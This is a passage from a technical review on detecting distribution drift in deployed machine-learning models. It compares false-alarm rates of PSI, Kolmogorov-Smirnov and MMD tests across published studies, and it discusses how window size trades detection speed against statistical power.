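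Random variation explains part of this. With no shift, ten bins and a large reference sample, PSI averages about 9/m, where m is the number of inputs in the deployment window. That is 0.18 at 50 inputs, so with 14 features at least one will nearly always exceed 0.2. At 100 inputs the average is 0.09, so the persistent alarms probably came from features with rare values, where nearly empty bins inflate the index.

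Singh's other results are less reliable. A test at a 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD and a density-difference test averaged no more than 0.6 such days. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. The tests may have been stricter than their stated level even before the correction.

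Pullu and colleagues studied much larger windows, using a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop's recommendation system. They divided it into 50 windows of about 2.75 million rows and changed a synthetic label in some of the later ones. Three of the five tests, which used a subsample of each window, raised alarms on 98% to 100% of the windows without an injected change. The per-feature Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did so because two columns of identifiers differed from the reference sample by about 0.20 in every window, while the injected change produced a gap of only about 0.06.

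A fast approximation of MMD worked better after Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using 29 windows from before the change. It detected 80% of the changed windows when the change flipped 5% to 10% of all labels, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. When the change flipped less than 0.6% of labels, it detected none, even though each window had millions of rows. The threshold depended mainly on one unusual window, whose statistic was about 20 times the average. They attribute that window to daily traffic patterns. Larger windows reduce sampling noise but not necessarily this kind of natural variation, so beyond some size more rows may add little power. The 3% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one alarm in 29 windows, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 17%.

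*AEGIS*, a framework for governing medical AI, includes a test on real data from two hospitals, with one row per patient. Its drift score ranked a batch from the second hospital above one from the first 82% of the time with 25 patients per batch, and every time with 100 or more. But at the preset alarm threshold, batches needed 500 patients before every one from the second hospital raised an alarm. With a threshold calibrated for 100 patients, the test could have detected the difference with a fifth of the data. None of the 100 batches from the first hospital raised an alarm, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

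### Waiting for the window to fill

A larger window also takes longer to fill, and Almansour and Tonguz warn that this delay can matter as much as computing time when a drone has to react quickly. A service that receives 50 inputs a day needs more than eight days to collect the 424 in the earlier example.

A sliding window can raise an alarm before new inputs fill it, but a large one still takes longer to detect an abrupt shift. If only the latest k of its m inputs have shifted, the affected fraction is k/m. With a very large reference sample and d = 768, 80% power then requires 2k²/m = 203/Ψ². For Ψ = 1, a window of 102 reaches 80% power after 102 shifted inputs, a window of 1,000 after 319 and a window of 10,000 after about 1,010. A small window is worse at detecting a weak shift that lasts. At Ψ = 0.25, a window of 102 has only 7% power even when every input in it has shifted, and 80%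 power requires a window of 1,625.

Published comparisons are mostly consistent with this trade-off. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports the same pattern in its experiments and selects a window length of 60. In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025), varying the window size from 750 to 1,500 made little difference to detection, but on one dataset the largest window located the time of the change less accurately.

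An engineer who expects both abrupt and gradual shifts can run a short and a long window side by side, each with half the permitted false-alarm rate.
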